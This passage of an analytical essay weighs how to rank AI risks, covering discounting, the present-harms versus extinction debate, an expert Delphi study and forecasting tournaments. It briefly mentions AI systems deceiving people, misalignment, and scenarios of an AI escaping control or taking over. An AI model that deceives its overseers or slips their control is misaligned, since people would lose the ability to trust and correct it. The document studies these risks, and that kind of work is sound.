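Whether that is reasonable depends on what the percentage stands for. **Pure time preference** means caring less about a harm because it comes later. **Discounting for uncertainty** means giving a predicted harm less weight because it may not happen. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, discounted for a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would become extinct. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that this implies only about a 90% chance of surviving a century. At that rate, a harm 100 years away keeps about 90% of its weight, roughly seventeen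 times as much as at 3%.

Parfit thought pure time preference indefensible. At 5% a year, he wrote, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (Compounding gives about 300 million, which barely weakens his argument.) He compared it to caring less about people at some rate "per yard" of distance from us, which nobody proposes. He didn't object to discounting for uncertainty, but he pointed out that predictions don't become less reliable by a steady percentage each year, and that many are more likely to come true in the long run. When AI risks are ranked by expected harm, the estimate for each hazard already includes its probability, so anyone who then discounts it for the same uncertainty counts that uncertainty twice.

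Parfit also examined several better reasons for treating later harms differently:

- *Money can grow.* A small sum invested today could pay for large compensation in twenty years. But this matters only if somebody will actually pay the victims, and no fund could compensate an extinct species.
- *Later generations may be richer.* A financial loss might then hurt them less. The reason is their wealth and not the date, so it doesn't apply to people whom a disaster kills or impoverishes.
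- *People owe more to those close to them.* Parents may put their own children before distant descendants. Parfit thought this weight should never fall to zero, and that it gives nobody permission to inflict grave harm on strangers. A government that expected its nuclear tests to kill several people couldn't justify them by moving the tests to another ocean.

Discounting can change a ranking, but at ordinary rates it offsets a large gap in expected deaths only when the delay is long. Suppose the invented hazard A causes its 900 expected deaths now, and hazard C causes its 80,000 after a delay.

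| Yearly discount rate | C's weighted deaths after 50 years | C's weighted deaths after 100 years | Delay at which C equals A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48,600 | 29,600 | 451 years |
| 3% | 18,200 | 4,200 | 152 years |
| 5% | 7,000 | 610 | 92 years |
| 10% | 680 | 6 | 47 years |

At a 3% discount rate, C still outranks A even if C is a century away. Rates of 5% and 10%, which Parfit described as common, reverse the order if the delay is long enough. But many people who worry about loss of control over AI expect it within a few decades, if at all. After 20 years at 3%, C would keep 55% of its weight, so a disagreement about its probability would affect its rank far more than discounting.

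The effect on Bostrom's calculation is much larger. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless future with a constant population is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years. Somebody who discounts at that rate can still rank extinction near the top, but mainly because of the people it would kill rather than the future generations it would prevent. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord acknowledges that comparisons of permanent changes are usually extremely sensitive to the rate of pure time preference, and looks for comparisons on which people can agree whatever rate they choose.

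### The case for present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors put present harms first in the reply to the pause letter that they published through DAIR. The people they had in mind included immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. They wanted these people to have a say in what happens to AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch has similarly argued for concentrating on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and lost privacy. Set out in steps, the argument is:

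1. AI systems are already harming people whom investigators can identify.
2. Many of these people have little power to avoid the harm or obtain redress.
3. Companies and governments could reduce the harm now.
4. Harms that are certain, unjust and possible to remedy have a stronger claim on our attention than speculative ones.
5. Present harms should therefore come first.

Certainty alone doesn't justify putting present harms first, because calculations of expected harm already give full weight to harms that are certain. Giving certainty extra weight means accepting more expected deaths in exchange for a surer result. That may be sensible when the alternative is a guess, but the remedy has to be certain as well as the harm. For example, auditors can show that a hiring tool rejects qualified women without knowing how to make employers stop discriminating.

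It is also unclear how much it matters that the victims are identifiable. A worker unfairly dismissed by an algorithm can describe what happened and demand redress from a particular company. Nobody can yet do this for the victims of a future pandemic. Parfit discussed radiation deaths where nobody can ever tell which cancers an accident caused, and he didn't think this made the deaths less important. Still, knowing who the victims are makes it easier to check whether a remedy has worked.

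The claim about justice is stronger, because measures such as expected deaths leave out justice. If a company profits from a system that harms poor or marginalised people, many people would say that the company wrongs them as well as harming them. A duty to stop wronging people could then come before a duty to prevent a larger misfortune. Defenders of long-term priorities can answer that future people have even less power, since they cannot vote, sue or protest. They can add that companies risking a catastrophe for profit also endanger people who never agreed to it. That answer works best if the risk is substantial, because without good evidence of danger it is hard to say that anybody has been wronged.

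Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a related case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools and reorganise around them. They regard a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals as speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. They argue that policymakers shouldn't rank dangers by probabilities based on neither past cases nor an accepted theory. They would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of failure, including ones nobody has predicted.

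People with opposing forecasts can both support resilience, which is part of its appeal. But anyone who declines to use a probability still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and spending nothing is reasonable only if the danger is small or no available measure would help. Resilience also does little against a harm that leaves nobody to recover. Swoboda and colleagues observe that leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. They think this uncertainty might justify drastic precautions, while Narayanan and Kapoor think similar uncertainty counts against drastic policies. Both positions are coherent, and the choice between them depends on whether a person fears a missed catastrophe more than the damage from a false alarm.

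The argument for putting present harms first also loses much of its force if the supposedly distant catastrophe is close. Suppose somebody gives a 1% chance to AI killing all 8 billion people within twenty years. The expected toll is 80 million deaths, almost all of them among people alive today. This calculation leaves out future generations, so it would persuade somebody with a person-affecting view, and a 3% annual discount rate would reduce the weight of those deaths by less than half. Somebody who prioritizes the catastrophe on these grounds isn't neglecting living people for the sake of unborn ones, but they still have to justify putting the chance at 1% rather than one in a million.

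Some of the most extreme harms may not require advanced AI. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish misuse and accidents from cases in which an AI system pursues its own goals, and only those cases typically assume human-level AI or better. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers turned a drug-design system into one that proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known ones. Designing a molecule on a computer is far from making and releasing it, and further still from causing human extinction. But the experiment shows that a system that already existed had a dangerous capability, so it is hard to dismiss every such concern as science fiction.

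### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the emphasis on extinction often make a different claim, that talking about it takes attention and resources from harms that are already happening. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the DAIR reply) has said this, as has an editorial in *Nature*. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from such statements in the media:

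1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. It therefore distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper isn't an outside view of the dispute. Swoboda and colleagues also say they built a plausible version of the argument rather than reporting any one critic's exact view. Some critics may make only the weaker claim that there is some distraction in certain areas. The evidence differs for public attention, research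 money and regulation.

On **public attention**, they cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald showing that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. Interest in present harms therefore didn't collapse, but its share of the attention paid to AI may still have fallen. ChatGPT made people more curious about AI in general, and interest in present harms might have grown more without the stories about extinction. Experimenters have since tested more directly whether reading about extinction makes people care less about other harms.

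Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies use distant dangers to distract from present harms. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's contracts stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which suggests that it wanted to keep those risks quiet. But these are only two incidents, and a company could apologise for an embarrassing product while its executives still used meetings with ministers to discuss superintelligence rather than present harms.

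Distraction is more plausible for **research money** than anywhere else, because a foundation with a fixed budget can't give the same dollar to two projects. Confirming it would take data on how particular funders changed their spending. Investment figures are weak evidence. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but that money was mostly going to companies to build products, while critics would worry about competition for grants and researchers' time. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT probably caused both the boom and the increased talk of danger. Grunewald found that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding, but this doesn't show how much they would have received otherwise.

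The claim about **regulation** is the least supported by the evidence Swoboda and colleagues give, which runs to 2024. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor has since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. Britain's AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think that is normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of local air pollution. These few prominent cases contradict the idea that politicians had stopped acting on present harms, though they cannot show how legislators everywhere spend their time.

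Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, but think concern about extinction may even increase attention to other risks. If talk of extinction did take money from work on discrimination, extinction would still be just as bad and just as likely. The distraction argument is therefore about priority rather than severity, and someone who thinks extinction is the worst risk could accept it and decide to talk about extinction less.

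### Views that reject the division

Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he didn't consider existentially serious. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that harms like those Gebru describes could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. She calls an existential risk **decisive** when an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or permanent decline. She calls it **accumulative** when many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

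She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals control networks of insecure household devices, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents, and financial markets crash. Because people no longer believe official information, governments struggle to restore order or cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, even though no single AI system is trying to destroy humanity.

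If Kasirzadeh is right, a ranking that treats each risk separately can miss the largest danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a long blackout and a breakdown of public trust each have a 10% chance of happening this decade, and that society can survive either one but not both at once. The chance of both is 1% if the two are unrelated, but 5% if half of all long blackouts happen during a breakdown of trust. An expert who rated the two risks one at a time could give each a moderate score and never rate the collapse that would follow if they happened together.

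The theory is weakest at its last step, from severe disruption to collapse without recovery. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is far more interconnected and that a local outbreak of COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. Her 2040 scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached. She also leaves open how anyone would recognise the critical threshold before society crossed it, and proposes computer simulations and better monitoring to find out. Until someone does that work, the theory justifies looking for interactions between risks but not ranking any particular risk higher.

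Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, with international monitoring of the most advanced AI, somewhat like the system for nuclear weapons. She thinks accumulative risks need many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. She would combine the two approaches, because separate bodies for "ethical" and "existential" risks could each overlook harms that build up between them.

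Others play down the division because present and future harms can have the same causes. A company racing a rival may release a biased hiring tool without testing it, and for the same reason may release a model that helps people make weapons. The *Nature* editorial criticized talk of doomsday for fueling a race between nations, while the pause letter was meant to halt a race between laboratories, so both sides were worried about competition. Weak oversight is another shared cause. Some researchers argue that carelessness, greed and bad regulation are what make AI dangerous, and that society should correct these failings whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would reduce many serious risks, but they think research on extreme scenarios is still needed to learn which human failings matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

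Even when present harms and catastrophes share a cause, the same remedy may not address both. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might reduce discrimination but, on some accounts of existential risk, would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Measures aimed at catastrophe can also miss present harms. One reason Newsom gave for his veto was that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might do as much damage. A regulator that inspected only the largest models might find one that could help to design a virus, but would not examine a small program used to choose who gets a job interview.

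## A panel of 272 experts rates 24 AI risks

Arguments about which AI risks to prioritize depend on estimates of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues collected such estimates for the 24 categories in the AI Risk Repository. They ran a **Delphi study**, an expert survey with several anonymous rounds in which participants see others' answers and may revise their own. The method suits subjects with little data, and anonymity makes it easier for participants to disagree with prominent experts.

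The panel ranked AI systems with dangerous capabilities highest, though the top scores are almost equal. It gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, but a financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe.

### The panel and its task

To find experts, the researchers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. To qualify, a person needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The 272 who took part came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. Among those who gave an affiliation, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at companies building the most advanced AI.

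In the October and November rounds, participants saw charts of the panel's earlier ratings, other people's comments with the names removed, and AI-generated summaries of those comments. Some changed their minds, including one who raised a rating for regulators "after further reflection". Another stood by their view while acknowledging that it might not be the consensus. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

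Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the participants, 163 said they knew about AI's lack of transparency, but only 34 said they knew about environmental harm. Limiting the ratings this way kept specialists from guessing about subjects they had never studied. But a different group rated each risk, so a gap between two scores may reflect differences between the raters rather than the risks.

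For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. In MIT FutureTech's example, an expert gives 20 points to the lowest level and 30, 30, 15 and 5 to the successively higher levels, for a mean severity of 2.55 on the 1-to-5 scale.

Every expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

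### Five levels of harm

The severity scale, which MIT FutureTech has published in full, covers ten kinds of harm. Four of them show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
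| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to societal collapse of privacy |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

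If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level any of those harms reached. Some of the equivalences are odd. Authoritarians taking over a country is at the same level as a leak of two million people's data, and election interference is at the same level as a broken leg.

The scale also has a gap just below its catastrophic level. Six experts tested a draft and said that its $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss was too low, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged, and they acknowledge that a loss of $50 billion now fits no level.

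### Five risks within 0.05 of a point

Under business as usual, the five highest scores were these:

| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
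| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

The top and fifth scores differ by only 0.05 of a point. If four of the 71 experts on false information had each scored that risk one level higher, it would have tied for first place.

The order also depends on which column is used to rank the risks. Competitive dynamics ranks above power centralization on mean severity but below it on chance of catastrophe, though neither lead means much. The intervals show roughly how far each average might move if the researchers had drawn a different group of similar experts, and all five include the range from 17% to 18%. They don't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong in general.

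False information and dangerous capabilities have similar mean ratings for different reasons. Without the points that experts gave to catastrophe, false information averages about 3.2 and dangerous capabilities about 3.1. The panel seems to expect more routine damage from false information and a greater chance of disaster from dangerous capabilities.

An average of 21.5% also doesn't show how much the experts agreed. They could all have said 21.5%, or a quarter could have said 80% and the rest 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that, on severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

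The scores are close, which may explain why summaries of the study differ. The paper's executive summary omits competitive dynamics from its list of the most severe risks. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a press release from the University of Queensland, where some of the researchers work, lists cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressures and governance failure as the top priorities. Governance failure isn't among the five highest-scoring risks.

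### Familiar harms and misalignment

Discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud all scored below the top five, so their means were under 3.44. With pragmatic mitigations, none of the three was among the five risks that stayed above 10%, but no risk fell below 5%, so the panel put the chance of each causing a catastrophe between 5% and 10%. That is surprisingly high for harms that most people think of as chronic rather than catastrophic.

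Some experts explained their ratings in written comments. One expert on discrimination gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm, because biased systems for hiring, credit, insurance and health care were spreading without adequate safeguards. Those points average 3.3, not far below the top-rated risks, even though none went to catastrophe. Another thought governments were already using AI to discriminate on purpose, and cited the treatment of the Uyghurs. An expert on privacy expected frequent substantial leaks and some severe ones, but thought a catastrophe would be rare, because someone would have to link data from several sectors and exploit it for a long time.

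**Misalignment** occurs when an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human goals or values. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17% under business as usual, level with competitive dynamics and well above false information, but its mean severity was too low for the top five. Ranking the risks by chance of catastrophe would move misalignment up and put false information eighth at best.

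Participants disagreed about whether misalignment is possible with current designs. Some wrote that AI systems had already shown that they can deceive and that developers had not widely adopted suitable controls. Others argued that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from the human values built into it. An average rating across the two groups may not reflect either group's view.

The definition of dangerous capabilities, the top-ranked category, covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned AI systems and malfunctions. An expert who feared an AI system escaping control and attacking power grids could have counted that scenario under dangerous capabilities, misalignment or both. Misalignment's absence from the top five therefore doesn't show that the panel ranked loss of control below false information.

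### What mitigation changes

Pragmatic mitigations lowered every risk's mean severity, by between 0.36 and 0.53 of a point. The difference between the smallest and largest falls is more than three times the gap between first and fifth place, so a change of order was likely. It shows up clearly in the chances of catastrophe:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
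| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |

PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press account of the study, gives the starting figure for environmental harm and the final figure for false information. Inequality and unemployment, at 11%, is the fifth risk that stayed above 10%.

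Environmental harm is outside the top five under business as usual, but with mitigations it is tied for the highest chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics drops from the leading group to well below it. A government would therefore get a different list if it asked which risks would remain after sensible regulation rather than which are worst today.

Saeri and colleagues offer three reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, measures against them may already be under way, or the risks may have started higher and had more room to fall. The starting point can't explain why environmental harm fell by 5 points and competitive dynamics by 10, since both began at about 17%. Perhaps experts thought that rules could restrain a race between companies, but that large models would keep using energy regardless of the rules, as one expert commented.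 However, different groups rated the two risks, and only 34 experts rated environmental harm.

The scenario was also vague. The researchers described it in one sentence because they thought that specifying, say, a percentage of national income would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. They concede that experts may have imagined different policies. Someone who imagined a few voluntary standards would expect a much smaller improvement than someone who imagined an international treaty.

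This scenario is the closest the study comes to asking what anybody can do about the risks. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so their results rank the risks by danger and not by priority, despite the word "prioritization" in the study's title.

Experts also rated seven groups, including members of the public and companies that supply computing power, on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. AI users and people affected by AI decisions had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies received most of the responsibility ratings of 4 or 5. Of 14 economic sectors, experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

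Saeri and colleagues think that disagreement about vulnerability is mostly about facts, while disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. For example, more data on AI-related harm wouldn't settle the argument of one participant who wanted users to bear more responsibility. This person compared AI to a knife and wrote that manufacturers would end up making blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings.

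### The same experts' top concerns

The researchers also let all 272 experts choose, from the full list of 24, up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. The most popular choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralization (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer share a basic set of facts (21.6%)
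- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

If everybody had picked three risks at random, each would have got 12.5%. So the leader did about twice as well as chance, but nearly three-quarters of the panel left it out of their top three. (PPC Land reports that fraud came first with 27%. In the paper, that position belongs to weapons and cyberattacks.)

Competitive dynamics and false information ranked in the top five for severity but were not among the five most common concerns. The two rankings differed especially widely on overreliance and unsafe use of AI, which came eighth for concern and twentieth for severity.

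Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks outside their own field because those risks were prominent, or because the experts cared about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. For overreliance, the scale is plausibly at least part of the explanation, because the category includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, and none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers either. A lonely teenager who gives up friends for a chatbot would hardly register on the scale unless it led to injury or financial loss.

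The 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance were eligible to answer both questions, so their answers could provide a test. If many of them scored overreliance low but still named it as a top concern, prominence outside one's field couldn't be the whole explanation.

Comments on this question show that experts can reasonably be concerned about a risk because it is more certain or leads to other harms, even if its worst possible outcome is not the most severe. One expert chose biased systems, misinformation and scams because they "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". Another chose privacy and security because failures there let criminals commit fraud, manipulate people and attack infrastructure.

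### A million deaths or $100 billion

The scale is inconsistent in the dollar value it implies for a death. Substantial harm begins at one casualty or $1 million, and severe harm begins at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both thresholds imply $1 million per death. The threshold for catastrophe implies only $100,000 per death. At $1 million per death, its financial threshold would have been $1 trillion.

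A higher dollar value per death makes the mismatch worse. The sample matrix in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* implies $10 million per death. At that rate, a $100 billion loss equals 10,000 deaths, which counts as severe rather than catastrophic in the scale's column for physical harm.

This favours risks that mostly cost money, such as fraud, cybercrime and job loss, over risks that mostly kill. It probably makes less difference to the largest disasters, because an attack that killed a million people would also cost far more than $100 billion. But it allows gradual financial damage to count in the same category as those disasters. It may also have raised the rating for environmental harm, since it is hard to imagine data centres devastating a continent by 2030 but much easier to imagine them causing $100 billion of damage worldwide.

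The ratings also depend on whether the $100 billion has to come from one event or can build up over five years, which would take only $20 billion a year. At least one expert seems to have assumed it can build up. Commenting on false information, this expert mentioned a catastrophic level of $20 billion and doubted that anyone could keep the damage below $100 billion in five years. An expert who was thinking of a single global crash would have given a much lower probability, even if they agreed about the yearly damage.

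The thresholds lower down the scale are even easier to reach, and PPC Land quotes a panellist who called the question "severely flawed" on these grounds. If 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 lost a year's work to AI, the damage would count as substantial even if everyone else benefited, because the lost pay would total $10 million, ten times the minimum for that level.

The panel's 10% figures therefore can't be read as a 10% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues think that making the levels equivalent across different harms would take a separate Delphi study on the scale. An easier first step would be to ask experts to estimate deaths and financial losses separately.

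The definition also weakens the researchers' comparison with other industries. They say that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and cite American dam-safety guidelines. Neil Thompson, a co-author, draws a similar comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If the 10% referred to mass deaths, they would be right. A 10% chance that a technology used worldwide will cause $100 billion of losses in five years is still serious, but it isn't what people picture when they think of a burst dam or a reactor accident.

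Adding the risks together would also be a mistake. If 18 unrelated risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But if the other catastrophes could happen only as part of one caused by dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5%. The researchers didn't ask about the combined probability. They warn that the risks are probably correlated, and MIT Sloan says that nobody should combine the figures, because the categories overlap.

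### Harm from AI, or harm from everything

Slattery (2026), one of the study's authors, announced the results in a forum post called *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI might not have increased the dangers, and might only have become associated with them because people were building it into almost everything.

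A panellist had raised much the same problem during the study, using the formula doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work as an example. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups, so those patients are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The panellist asked whether to count all these deaths, or only those beyond what would have happened without the formula. Without it, doctors might use an expensive blood test, which the same patients' insurance might not cover.

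Other comments suggest that some experts did count harm from every source. One supported a high rating for loss of consensus reality by citing the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI-generated falsehoods may worsen conflicts like these, but it would be wrong to attribute all the harm to AI.

Counting this way would change the order of the ratings as well as their level. Fraud, political conflict and inequality did enormous damage before modern AI existed, so their scores would rise a great deal if experts included that damage. The score for misalignment would stay the same, because misalignment can't exist without AI. Two experts who agreed about everything AI will do by 2030 could therefore rank fraud and misalignment in opposite orders if only one of them counted this way.

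The researchers describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not as measured frequencies. Slattery says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the study identifies what experts think is worth attention and doesn't claim that these things will definitely happen. That is a fair defence against the charge of false precision, but it doesn't answer Grilo's objection, because experts still need to know whether they are estimating the total damage or only the part that AI adds.

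Some scores may also reflect risks that belong to other categories. Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", so its high score may count some of those risks twice. The official definition of false information covers only what AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, but the expert who cited the $20 billion level was talking about scams, which belong under fraud.

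### Who chose to answer, and what the scale left out

People who worry about AI are more likely to complete a long survey about its dangers. The researchers invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. About 110 others came through the public form and professional networks, but nobody knows how many people saw the form and didn't respond.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that people may be especially worried about the subject they specialise in. They chose specialists over people with proven forecasting records because telling 24 technical risks apart takes detailed knowledge. They accept that this choice may have made the probabilities less accurate. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, but they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe.

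Self-selection is a bigger problem for the level of the ratings than for their order, because the ranking would stay the same if every group of specialists exaggerated its own risk equally. But there is no reason to expect equal exaggeration, and with gaps of a few hundredths of a point, even a slight difference could change which risk comes first. The question about top concerns is a partial check because everyone answered it. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and dangerous capabilities are near the top there too, so they don't rank high just because specialists rated their own fields.

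The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis. Many of the panellists are co-authors of the paper, though a core team of five ran the study and declared no competing interests.

The published charts omit **AI welfare**, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be capable of suffering. The severity scale had no column for harm to such systems, so the researchers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Many found this difficult, and several said that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues ask readers not to take the resulting low score as a judgement that the subject is unimportant, and they note that the scale probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason. The claim that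 all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe still includes AI welfare.

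## Forecasts and surveys of AI researchers

On average, the Delphi panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave AI as a whole a 0.35% chance of causing one by 2030, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave it 0.01%. The tournament counted only disasters that killed hundreds of millions of people, which could explain much of the difference from the panel. But both tournament groups answered the same question, so this definition doesn't explain why their estimates differed by a factor of 35.

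In the latest large survey of people who publish AI research, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. Yet 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 43% thought the same about an AI system causing a catastrophe.

### Probabilities and worries

A good forecasting question describes an event precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened. For example, "Will AI kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100?" includes a cause, a threshold and a deadline. Forecasters answer with a probability, which readers can compare with other forecasts and, if the deadline is soon enough, with what happens.

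The question "How much concern does AI-generated misinformation deserve?" has no threshold, and no event could prove an answer wrong. A researcher might answer "extreme" because they think that the harm is certain, that it is severe, or that nobody is addressing it. People who agree on the facts can therefore give different ratings.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the forecasts of 169 participants. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were **superforecasters**, people who had forecast unusually accurately in past tournaments. Participants made their own forecasts, then argued in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, rewarded both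 careful forecasts and persuasive explanations.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median answers were:

| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
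| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2100 is less than six times as high. In percentage points, the gap grows from about a third of a point to almost ten. So the table alone doesn't make clear whether the two groups agree more over longer time horizons. The Institute returned to this question in its next study.

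The superforecasters also ranked the risks differently depending on the severity threshold. For a catastrophe by 2100, they put nuclear war first at 4%, ahead of AI at 2.13% and biological threats at 1.8%. For extinction, they put AI first at 0.38% and nuclear war well behind at 0.074%. This makes sense if a nuclear war could kill a billion people but would probably leave survivors, whereas a hostile AI system might go on to kill everyone. They also thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 was fifty times as likely as an AI catastrophe.

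All these figures are for AI as a single hazard, so they can't show whether forecasters would rank AI-designed viruses above loss of control, or either above fraud.

Months of argument changed few minds. The superforecasters' records are a reason to trust them, but *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that they earned those records on short-range questions. Skill at forecasting next year's elections may not carry over to the year 2100. The experts know more about AI, but some of them presumably went into the field because it already worried them. Prizes also do little to encourage accurate forecasts of human extinction, because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting it.

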